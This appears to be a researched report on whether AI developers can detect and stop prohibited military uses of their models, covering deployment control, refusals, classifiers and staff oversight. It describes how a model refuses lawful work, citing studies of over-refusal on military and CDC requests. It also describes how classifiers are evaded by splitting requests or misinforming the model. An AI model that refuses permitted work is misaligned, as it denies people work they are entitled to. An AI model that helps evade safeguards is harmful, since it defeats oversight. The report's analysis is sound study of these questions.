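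Anthropic's weapons exception allows strikes that a person orders. Requiring a human order is a meaningful safeguard only if people actually check the targets, and Anthropic cannot tell whether someone reviewed a target carefully or just clicked to approve it.

Anthropic's lack of information also weakens its claim to know best how its models fail. The claim holds for failures in testing, but after a mistake in a real operation, the Pentagon may know more than Anthropic. When an airliner crashes, the manufacturer normally helps with the investigation and can correct a design fault. Anthropic could not correct a flaw that contributed to a strike unless someone told it about the flaw.

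### How Microsoft learned about Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military is the best-documented case of a supplier discovering a prohibited use. On August 6, 2025, Davies and Abraham reported in The Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'* that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic spying agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud, using a system that had been running since 2022. Leaked documents suggested that by July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio.

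Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but the company did not discover this use of its technology by itself. In May 2025, after employee protests, it said its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza.

The August article led Microsoft to open a new review with an outside law firm. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Smith wrote that the review had confirmed parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

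Microsoft did this by reviewing its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and employees' messages, without reading the customer's files. To bill a customer, a cloud company has to know how much storage the customer uses, where, and which services it pays for. An AI developer with similar records might notice that a small Pentagon office had started sending 300,000 nearly identical requests a day, which would be a reasonable prompt to ask about case A.

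But Microsoft had held much of this information for years before understanding what it meant. A company can use its business records to confirm a suspicion, but someone usually has to raise it first. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its reporters had sources with information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

Microsoft also acted late, 50 days after the article and about three years after the unit began storing the calls. According to the Guardian's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025), the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, and sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Cutting off access therefore probably did not end the surveillance.

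Microsoft cut off one unit without ending its other work for the Israeli government, including cybersecurity. It could do this because it ran the cloud itself and could disable individual subscriptions. Anthropic did not have this option with Claude Gov.

Journalists would also have a harder time exposing case A. The reporters on the Israeli story used leaked Microsoft documents and had sources in both Microsoft and the unit. On a classified US network, fewer people would know about the project, and anyone who described it to a reporter could go to prison.

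### Starlink

SpaceX has had much more control over Starlink, its satellite internet service, than Microsoft or Anthropic had over their products. A satellite network needs the approximate location of each terminal it serves, so SpaceX can see where customers use the service and can switch it off in an area, or for a single terminal, without anyone's help.

Ukraine's military has depended on Starlink since the first weeks of the Russian invasion in 2022. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the service was "never intended to be weaponized" and that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of it to control drones, according to Reuters. SpaceX could learn of such uses without a leak or asking a partner, because a terminal's location and speed are good evidence of its purpose. For example, a terminal crossing the Black Sea at 70 kilometers an hour may well be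 on an attack boat. An AI developer rarely has such simple evidence of how its model is being used.

Musk's decisions about Starlink coverage also explain why militaries fear this kind of control. Reuters' *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory from Russia* (2025) reports that in September 2022 Musk ordered coverage cut in areas that included part of the Kherson region. Ukrainian troops suddenly lost communications, drones watching Russian forces went dark, and artillery units had trouble aiming. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

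In a better-known case, Musk refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn on Starlink coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Albergotti repeats the report from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk that he cut off coverage in the middle of the operation, but Isaacson later corrected this, as coverage there was already off. The result for the Ukrainians planning the attack was the same either way. But declining to extend a service is easier to defend than withdrawing one that soldiers already rely on, and an AI developer faces a similar choice between refusing to supply its next model and disabling the current one.

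The Pentagon responded in 2023 by agreeing to pay for several hundred additional terminals for Ukraine under terms that let it decide where they would work, according to the New York Times' *Elon Musk's Unmatched Power in the Stars* (2023). An important customer may therefore be able to negotiate away a supplier's ability to cut off service.

### A contract that reportedly forbids cutting off access

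Israel appears to have protected itself in advance against losing access. In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. The Guardian's *Revealed: Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret 'wink' to sidestep legal orders* (2025), based on leaked Israeli documents, reports that the contract bars both companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel violates their terms of service. A company that suspended or restricted access would face financial penalties and a lawsuit. Israeli officials reportedly wanted this protection because they expected employees and shareholders to pressure the companies to withdraw.

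Google disputes some of this. It says the ministries that use its cloud have agreed to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Both statements could be true, since a contract could require Israel to follow the rules but leave Google unable to suspend service if Israel broke them.

Google also seems to have known before it won the contract that it could not fully monitor what Israel did with its services. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes an internal report that warned of this. Employees have protested against Nimbus for years, and Google fired dozens of them after sit-ins in April 2024. They could raise an alarm, but if the reported terms are accurate, Google had given up the most obvious response, which is to cut off access.

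These cases differ in who had the information and in what the supplier could do with it:

| Case | Who held the records | Who raised the alarm | How long it took | Could the supplier cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in the Venezuela raid | The Pentagon and its contractors | An Anthropic official reportedly asked Palantir, which told the Pentagon | Soon after the raid | Not once the model was deployed |
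| Claude and the Minab strike | The Pentagon and its contractors | The press | Amodei did not know Claude's role in June | Not once the model was deployed |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Israel had the content; Microsoft had business records | Journalists with leaked documents | About three years, then 50 days to act | Yes, for one unit |
| Starlink in Ukraine | SpaceX | SpaceX | Less than a year | Yes, by area or terminal |
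| Project Nimbus | Mostly Israel | Employees and journalists | Protests began in 2021 | Reportedly not without breaching the contract |

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Michael's fear that Anthropic might disable Claude during fighting had little technical basis. Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, did not dispute that the company was unable to alter a deployed model, according to S&P Global.

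This is because Anthropic's part ends once it has trained a model and handed it over. Amazon's Top Secret Cloud then runs a copy, and officials reach it through Palantir's software. The copy does not degrade or change by itself, and it works without Anthropic's servers. If Anthropic learned about case A, the analysts could still be using the same Claude a year later.

According to Fortune (2026), Hamilton argued that the danger lay in future updates, which Anthropic could use as a "kill switch". An update would be a slow and unreliable kill switch, because a sabotaged version would have to pass the Pentagon's tests, and the Pentagon could keep the old one.

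The D.C. Circuit gave a better answer when it wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). A military that never installs a new version soon falls behind one that does. Anthropic could not stop Claude during a battle, but it could refuse to supply the next model, and it decides how each new model behaves. This gives it considerable influence over a year or two, but it doesn't help a developer that wants to stop a particular project within a week.

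The refusal Michael worries about ("some refusal happened") is also different from a cut-off. If Claude refuses a request during an operation, its refusal comes from training that ended months earlier, and nobody at Anthropic has made a decision about the operation or even knows about it. This may make little difference to the officer whose request fails, but it means that Anthropic could not use refusals to respond to a violation it had just discovered.

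Anthropic could also have asked its partners to block Claude. Amazon runs the machines and Palantir controls the software that officials use, so either could presumably have done so. But both have large government businesses to protect. Albergotti describes Palantir as opposed in principle to controlling how the US government uses its technology, so it would have been unlikely to agree.

### When a threat to withdraw works

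A developer that cannot switch off a deployed model can still threaten to leave, and the threat is most effective when the customer has no substitute. In early 2026, Claude was the only model the Pentagon used on classified networks, and Michael said Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after President Trump ordered agencies to stop, because the order gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

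The Pentagon seems to have reduced this dependence quickly. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He has also said that Palantir has worked hard since the dispute to let customers swap models safely (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic*). Palantir benefits from telling customers that switching is easy, and a new model could be worse at some tasks without visibly failing. Still, seven months after Michael's podcast interview, the Pentagon was evidently much less dependent on any one developer.

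If the military can easily switch models, a developer's abrupt withdrawal does less harm, which addresses the Pentagon's most reasonable fear. Withdrawal also becomes less effective at preventing a prohibited use. If the office in case A can change models in a day, a developer that discovers the project can stop the use of its own model, but the analysts will probably finish the profiles with another developer's.

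## How well do refusals and classifiers stop a prohibited use?

Refusals and classifiers work best on requests that are dangerous whoever sends them, such as for help making nerve gas. Requests that serve mass surveillance or autonomous attacks are harder to recognize, because the same words could come from a permitted project. These safeguards would probably miss much of cases A and B, and they sometimes block lawful work.

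### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually wait until late in a model's training to teach it to refuse. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method: the developer assembles a set of safety examples, then either trains the model to imitate good answers or rewards it for the answers people prefer. A model that has seen many examples of declining to help a stranger build a bomb will also decline similar requests that were not in its training examples.

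Training stores a model's tendency to refuse certain requests in its weights, so refusals work even in a disconnected data center that the developer can't reach. However, the developer can change this tendency only by training a new version.

The line between permitted and prohibited uses is also unclear. A model trained on civilian examples may learn to treat talk of killing as a sign of misuse, but that sign is of little use in an army, where such talk is common. A targeting officer might routinely ask for help prioritizing targets for drone strikes, but the consumer version of ChatGPT declined such a request, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

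### How a classifier scores and blocks

The developer of a classifier sets a score threshold and decides what the system does above it, such as blocking the answer, recording the exchange or alerting a person. A lower threshold catches more prohibited requests but also more harmless ones.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that keeps Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes rules about what is allowed, generates example conversations from them, and trains the classifiers on the examples. A program called a probe, which needs little computing power, checks every exchange using numbers Claude computes internally. The probe passes suspicious-looking exchanges to a second stage, a stronger classifier that reads the question and answer together because an answer can look harmless without the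 question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that an earlier version sent about 10% of exchanges to the second stage.

FitzGerald and colleagues point out that a filter outside the model is much easier to change or remove than a trained refusal. OpenAI can therefore update its classifiers when it finds a gap, but a customer with enough influence can also get the company to make them less strict.

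### What a request does not show

In his leaked memo, Amodei argued that a model doesn't know whether a human is in the loop, whether its data comes from Americans or foreigners, or whether customers consented to the use of that data. Case A shows how much this matters. Each of the analysts' requests could come from someone with an ordinary reason to send it:

| Request in case A | Who else might send it |
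|---|---|
| Remove duplicate rows from a table of devices, places and times | A delivery company |
| Match each device to the address where it spends the night | A city planning its bus routes |
| List the devices that are often in the same place | A health agency tracing an outbreak |
| Describe one person's weekly routine, including clinics and places of worship | A detective with a warrant |

Amodei's point applies to some of these requests more than others. The last one looks like surveillance, and the home address in Ohio strongly suggests that the data is about an American. A classifier trained to spot profiles of Americans might well catch it. But a Pentagon security office might send an identical request for a good reason, if it had bought the same records to find out what a foreign spy could learn about US soldiers. Distinguishing the two projects requires information about who is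 on the list and why, and the model can get that only from the analyst or the software.

The analysts also split the work into parts, without meaning to hide anything. One has the model clean the files on Monday, another has it write the matching code on Wednesday, and a third asks it for the summaries a week later. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time cannot take the whole project into account. Once the model has written the matching code, the office can run the code on two million people without sending the model another request.

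Anthropic found that attackers could get past its earlier classifiers by splitting harmful information into parts that looked harmless. A classifier that reads both sides of a conversation makes such attacks harder, but it doesn't help if the parts are spread over 300 conversations between several analysts and the model.

In case B, a request likewise doesn't show whether an officer will confirm each target. The software could add a statement that one will, but the model can't check it, and an update after testing could make it false.

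Refusals can still stop the most blatant requests. If a user wrote that no human would approve the attacks, a suitably trained model could decline. However, Amodei wrote that getting around a refusal is often "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing". An honest mistake would have the same effect. If an analyst wrongly believes that a file covers only foreigners and describes it that way, the model will probably go ahead.

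### The "safety theater" memo and OpenAI's answer

In his 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees, Amodei called safeguards like OpenAI's "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications, The Decoder reports, though he allowed that they "don't have zero efficacy". He was just as dismissive of a classifier that Palantir had offered both companies to block certain uses. He believed Palantir thought Anthropic's problem was unhappy employees and was selling a way to placate them. OpenAI does not work with Palantir on its Pentagon projects, according to a person who knows the company's plans.

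On March 5, the day after the leak, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, apologized for the memo's tone. He said that he had written it within hours of the February 27 announcements, that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and that it was by then an "out-of-date assessment". The memo had angered several people who had mostly sympathized with Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*. Critics pointed out that many of the OpenAI employees it insulted had signed letters supporting Anthropic's position.

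The "80%" figure was never a measurement, and it would be unfair to treat it as Amodei's settled opinion. He was also criticizing a competitor that had just won the work his company lost. But his apology does not weaken the memo's technical argument about the information available to a model, which is strong for both cases.

OpenAI makes a reasonable case for its own approach. It says other developers have "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and rely mainly on usage policies. This is consistent with Claude Gov, whose monitor could not block anything. OpenAI says it will not supply models without safety training, and was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" to improve performance. A classifier can check requests from analysts who haven't read the usage policy, whom the policy alone would not stop.

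OpenAI also argues that several layers protect better than one. Suppose trained refusals stop 80% of prohibited requests and a classifier catches 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share that gets through is:

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%

However, the mistakes are probably related, because the model and the classifier read the same text. If neither can tell that the data came from a broker, both will let the request through. In the worst case, the model answers every request that the classifier misses, and 10% get through instead of 2%. A second layer helps most when it has different information, so someone who knows what the office is working on adds more than another program reading the same words.

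An OpenAI spokesperson said in September that the company's tools support legitimate national security work "while refusing uses that cross the red lines we publicly announced", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The tools can refuse a prohibited use only when they detect it. The safeguards were also unfinished when OpenAI first expressed confidence in them. The Decoder reports that the companies planned to settle open questions about technical safety mechanisms during a three-month implementation period.

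### Nine true alerts in a thousand

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when prohibited requests are rare. Suppose Pentagon users send a model a million requests a day, of which 10 are prohibited. A classifier catches 90% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Share of alerts that are true: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

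Only about one in 112 of the classifier's alerts is for a prohibited request. The classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, but harmless requests are about 100,000 times as common as prohibited ones.

If the classifier blocks everything it flags, about 1,000 lawful requests fail every day. If it alerts reviewers instead, people with security clearances have to read 1,009 exchanges a day. At five minutes each, that takes 84 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven people. They would be reading the same ambiguous text as the classifier, so they might clear some of the nine real cases by mistake.

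Half of the alerts would be real if the classifier wrongly flagged only nine harmless requests a day, which would require its false alarm rate to fall from 0.1% to about 0.0009%.

Reviewers can do better by counting alerts for each office. If all nine true alerts in case A came from one small office, they would stand out against a thousand others spread across the department. This works less well if offices with permitted intelligence projects set off the classifier just as often.

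### What the measured error rates cover

The 0.1% in the example is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues set some of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection of chatbot logs. Anthropic has published results for three systems:

| Classifier | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38% of harmless requests |
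| Constitutional Classifiers++, January 2026 | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of harmless requests |
| Nuclear weapons classifier, August 2025 | 94.8% of concerning test requests | None in the test, some in real use |

Of a million harmless requests, the older of the first two systems would wrongly stop about 3,800 and the newer one about 500. The newer system also adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the older one. With 500 false alarms instead of 1,000, the share of alerts in the example that are real would double, but only to about 1.8%.

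These results show that classifiers can be good at recognizing dangerous weapons knowledge. They are much weaker evidence about Anthropic's two exceptions, since none of the three systems was built to detect surveillance or autonomous attacks. Instructions for making a chemical weapon are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so the text alone is usually enough to identify them as dangerous. A table of locations usually can't be judged that way. Unlike the human testers, who were trying hard to get past the classifiers, the analysts in case A could get past one without trying.

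The false alarm rates may carry over even less well to classified networks. Anthropic measured the 0.05% rate on a month of ordinary Claude traffic, in which most people never mention weapons. People on a classified network routinely discuss weapons and targets, so a classifier tuned on civilian conversations might flag a large share of an intelligence office's normal work.

Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, which spent a year testing Claude and then supplied a list of warning signs. Even with that help, it can be hard to tell a legitimate researcher from someone trying to build a bomb, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes. The classifier made no false alarms on hundreds of artificial test requests, but on real conversations it flagged people who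 were only discussing news from the Middle East.

The test was also much easier than real use because about 73% of its requests were concerning, compared with 0.001% in the example above. That share is implied by the classifier's results, since it caught 94.8% of the concerning requests, made no mistakes on the harmless ones and was right 96.2% of the time overall. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 100 harmless requests could still have a true false alarm rate of up to about 3%, which would mean 30,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

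Anthropic corrected the Middle East mistakes by adding a step that summarizes several flagged conversations together, which made it clear that they were about current events. The same method might help in case A by showing that one office's requests belong to a single project. But it covers only conversations the classifier has already flagged, so it would miss the routine requests to clean up a table.

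### Lawful work that gets blocked

A safeguard can also fail by blocking work the contract allows. The best-known example in the Anthropic dispute occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The government's lawyers mentioned it repeatedly in court. An email in the record describes the problem as "now almost resolved", so Anthropic's fix evidently took some time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had caused the problem deliberately or carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

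The ruling does not describe the refused prompts, but a disease agency has to ask about dangerous germs, so safeguards against biological weapons would be an obvious cause of the refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested whether models would screen biological sequences for danger, using 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished them better, refusing 71 of the stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Screening for danger is safety work, so refusing even the toxin stand-ins was unhelpful.

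Two 2026 studies measured refusals on military questions and got very different results. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and therefore benefits if ordinary models look unsuitable. US Army veterans wrote 221 requests that soldiers might realistically make, and the researchers put them to 31 public models. Some of the results were:

| Model | Refused | Answered |
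|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 66.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 45.1% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 95.2% | 4.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 98.2% | 1.8% |

The remaining replies were mostly vague or blank. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned nothing for 12.8% of requests, probably because a separate filter blocked the answer.

These rates, including GPT 5.2's 95%, apply to questions that the veterans chose because a model was likely to consider them unsafe, not to everything a soldier might ask. The veterans left out routine work, such as the supply tables and travel forms that fill much of a military day. The researchers also tested public versions of the models, but developers can adapt the ones they supply to the Pentagon.

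*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and found that refusals were rare. One question was about when an attack that would kill 15 civilians is lawful. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 almost never refused. A few other models declined questions about when a unit may fire, apparently because of words like "engage" and "hostile intent".

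Most of the gap between the studies probably comes from the questions. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns and colleagues asked about rules, often with the correct rule among the answers, and edited out violence so that keywords would not set off safety filters. The results for DeepSeek R1 show how much the choice of questions matters. It had the lowest refusal rate of the public models in the EdgeRunner study but was among the less reliable in *ARMOR 2025*, with refusals in nine of the twelve categories.

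Neither study shows how often the Pentagon's own models refuse lawful work, but both support the Pentagon's complaint that civilian safeguards can interfere with such work, especially on questions about violence. Johns and colleagues add that even rare refusals can matter when the question is urgent, such as whether a unit is authorized to fire.

### The "minimal refusal rates" papers

In September 2026, The Intercept published documents it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. They show that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for models that seldom refuse. One document, a version of OpenAI's contract labeled P00003, lists among the things OpenAI would deliver "OpenAI Mission Models", which are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003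 that day.

OpenAI denies that it accepted the phrase. A spokesperson said the document appeared to be an earlier draft, and that the company had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had removed it. The Pentagon's statements were less consistent:

- The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.
- A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version.
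- Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation.
- Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, without a definite date.
- A Pentagon spokesperson then said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI.

The February 27 agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all of its text, so outsiders can't tell whether the phrase is gone or what replaced it. The Intercept has a conflict of interest because it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the disputed words come from the government's document.

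The papers are good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to. OpenAI's denial also does not rule out a model with very few refusals, since a company can build one without a clause requiring it.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, reads "minimal refusal rates" as "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also have a milder meaning, that the model should stop refusing legitimate military questions, much as the CDC wanted Claude to answer questions about disease. A model could meet that standard and still refuse to profile Americans. But the phrase includes no exception for such refusals, and a team judged on its refusal rate would have reason to remove useful refusals along with mistaken ones.

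The "System Oversight" section of the February 27 agreement is also entirely blacked out. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI. The government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the difference does not show that OpenAI negotiated better protection.

### Google's duty to adjust its filters

eWeek, citing The Information, reports that Google's agreement requires it to help adjust its AI safety settings and filters when the government asks. Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind researcher who had criticized the contract's "aspirational language", said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. According to Fortune, he said Google had committed to "modify safety filters at government request".

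One sensible use of the clause is to have Google fix a filter that keeps blocking intelligence reports because they mention bombs, since Google knows its filters best. Anthropic did similar work for the CDC, though it had no publicly known duty to do so.

It is unclear from the reported wording whether Google may decline a request, or whether some filters are off limits. In case A, the office might complain that a filter was blocking its profiles. If the office's lawyers considered the project lawful, Google would have little basis to object, since it has also agreed that it can't veto lawful decisions. Google might learn of the project through the complaint and then have to help it continue.

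The clause may not cover refusals trained into the model, because "settings and filters" most naturally means controls outside the model, which Google can change quickly. If Gemini itself refused to write the profiles, the Pentagon might need a new version of the model, and the reported text does not clearly require Google to train one.

### When a safeguard blocks a use the contract allows

A safeguard may block an officer's request even when the request is lawful and the contract permits it. The safeguard prevails at first, because the officer gets no answer, but what happens next depends on the contract.

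Google's reported terms require it to help when the government asks for a change, whereas OpenAI appears to have the final say under its own terms. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, but that phrase comes from its own explanation, not the contract language it quoted. Under the quoted language, the Pentagon "may use" the system for all lawful purposes. OpenAI could argue that this permission doesn't guarantee an answer to every request, and that the contract also mentions "safety and oversight protocols". The Pentagon could reply that the permission means little if the company can block any lawful use. An unpublished clause may settle the question.

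Hegseth's January memo supports the Pentagon's reading, at least if "usage policy constraints" includes trained refusals. The D.C. Circuit's ruling that a model's trained limits can count as a supply chain risk also supports it. A developer that formally has full discretion over its safeguards might therefore use that discretion cautiously, and quietly loosen any filter that annoys an important customer.

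The companies could avoid some of these conflicts by deciding in advance which safeguards block a use and which only raise an alert. Stopping the profiles in case A for a day while someone checks where the data came from would do little harm, because the work isn't urgent. A ship's crew under missile attack can't wait for a review, so an alert that someone reads afterwards would be safer. But the classifier would need information about which situation it was being used in, and the developer would have to rely on the Pentagon or its software to provide it.

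## What can a developer's own staff do inside a military deployment?

Engineers on site may learn what a project is for, but nothing OpenAI has published gives its staff the power to stop a particular use of its models. Secrecy rules may also keep them from telling their managers what they have seen. They can still advise the military, decline to help with a task, and report wrongdoing through a few official channels.

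### What the engineers and researchers do

A forward-deployed engineer's main job is to make the product work for the customer. In a military unit, this could mean connecting the model to the unit's databases, writing the standing instructions for a certain type of report, or working out why the model gave a wrong answer.

Forward-deployed engineers also help a company sell. In the podcast interview that Ma describes, Emil Michael attributed Anthropic's strong position in the Pentagon partly to other AI companies having been less aggressive in supplying them. Once an engineer has helped a unit build its daily routine around a model, the unit will find it harder to switch. That gives the developer some influence, but an engineer whose task is to get the unit to use the model more has little incentive to question what the unit uses it for.

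Safety researchers study how models fail, so they might warn a unit that the model identifies vehicles much less reliably at night or tends to present guesses about an enemy's intentions as fact. They can also use what they learn to improve the model's refusals and the classifiers that check requests.

### What OpenAI has said about their role

OpenAI says its cleared safety researchers will "help improve systems over time", but its promise to keep them "in the loop" is ambiguous. In debates about weapons, the phrase usually means that a human approves each attack. OpenAI's researchers will probably hear about problems and give advice, since there would be far too many requests for them to approve each one.

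OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many staff the company will send, which records they may see, or whether any of them can stop a particular use of its models. The contract language it quoted does not mention staff, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has to admit them.

Before the deal, a source told Axios that OpenAI wanted cleared researchers who could track how the military used its technology and advise the government on risks. The announcement of the deal does not mention tracking by staff. OpenAI may have left it out of the announcement, or the Pentagon may have refused it. Axios had warned that OpenAI's proposals could face the same objection as Anthropic's, which was that they gave a private company too much influence over government work.

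OpenAI also expects to join a Pentagon working group with other AI developers, cloud providers, and the department's policy and operational staff. OpenAI could raise an employee's general concerns there, such as how models handle Americans' data. The group seems less suited to a complaint about one secret project.

### What staff could notice

In case A, the analysts think their work is legal, so they might well ask for help. For example, if the code that matches devices to home addresses runs too slowly, an OpenAI engineer might come to fix it. The engineer would see a table of two million devices, many of them at addresses in Ohio, could ask why the office has it, and might learn more from the answer than from a month of classifier scores.

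But this depends on the office asking for help. If the code works, no engineer may ever visit.

Reading requests from a distance is a poor substitute. Suppose 20 cleared employees each read 100 randomly chosen exchanges a day, out of a million. They would see 0.2% of the total. If 10 of the requests in case A look clearly like surveillance, the chance that anyone reads at least one of them is:

1 − 0.998¹⁰ ≈ 0.02, or 2%

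The employees could improve those odds by reading only the exchanges that a classifier flags, but then they would miss whatever the classifier misses.

In case B, the engineer who connects the model to the drones would be the most useful person, because they would know whether an officer has to confirm each target. If an integrator builds the system, that engineer probably works for the integrator. An OpenAI engineer who only helped turn spoken orders into instructions might never see the part of the system that releases the weapon.

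### Clearances and secrecy

To see classified information, a person needs both a security clearance that covers its level of secrecy and a "need to know", meaning that an authorized official has decided the person requires the information for their work. The engineer who fixes the slow code in case A might therefore see the table but not the memo explaining why the office bought the data.

The same rule bars an engineer from describing a classified project to a manager who lacks the clearance or the need to know, even if that manager is responsible for enforcing the usage policy. An engineer who did so could lose their clearance and job, and in serious cases go to prison. An employee may therefore know about a breach of the policy without being able to tell the managers who enforce it.

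A developer could reduce this problem by getting the Pentagon to agree in advance that a particular cleared manager and a cleared lawyer may hear about suspected breaches. OpenAI's announcement does not mention such an arrangement.

The Pentagon also controls whether a developer's staff can work inside the deployment. It can refuse to admit someone or withdraw their security clearance, and under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, courts rarely review the merits of clearance decisions.

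### Technicians who keep aircraft flying

Militaries relied on contractors' technicians long before they used language models. The Afghan air force was an extreme example. In April 2021, the US inspector general for Afghanistan's reconstruction reported an assessment that none of the force's aircraft types could stay effective in combat for more than a few months without contractor support. The contractors left that year as part of the US withdrawal.

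The technicians largely determined whether the air force could fly, but they chose neither its destinations nor its targets. They also left because of US policy, not by their own choice.

An AI developer's engineers probably have less influence than those mechanics, because a helicopter soon needs new parts and a deployed copy of Claude does not wear out. If the engineers left, the unit would have trouble fixing faults and adding new data sources, but the analysts in case A could keep using the tools they already had.

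Aircraft maintenance offers one useful model for AI. A mechanic who finds a dangerous fault can normally decline to certify the aircraft as safe, which grounds it until an authorized person clears it. The mechanic judges whether the aircraft is safe, not whether the mission is justified. A developer could ask for similar authority over a model that fails a reliability test, though the Pentagon might still see this as a veto.

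### "You do not get to make operational decisions"

At a staff meeting on March 3, four days after OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon, Sam Altman described the limits on the company's role. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told employees, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's expertise on how to apply the technology but did not want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good or bad ideas. His examples were the strike on Iran and the operation in Venezuela, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026).

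Altman also suggested that wanting to make such decisions may have contributed to the tension between the Pentagon and Anthropic. But Anthropic's stated position was similar. In his February 26 statement, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The companies differed more over whether a supplier may rule out a whole category of use in advance.

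Technical advice and operational decisions are also hard to separate. Suppose a safety researcher finds that the model mistakes ambulances for military trucks in blowing dust, and a unit plans to use it in a desert the next morning. A warning about this would be technical, but following it would mean changing the operation. Under Altman's rule, the researcher can warn the commander, who can ignore the warning.

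OpenAI's influence therefore depends heavily on how much the Pentagon values its help. Tillipman quotes Altman as hoping that good models will keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". Officers might change their plans on the advice of a researcher they trust, even one with no formal power, but they might also stop inviting a researcher to meetings if they find that person annoying.

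### The dispute over a telephone call

The Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking the kind of authority that Altman disclaimed. In a memo of March 2, Michael wrote that the company had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He was referring to December 4, 2025, when, according to his court declaration, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it "would have to call" in real time for an exception.

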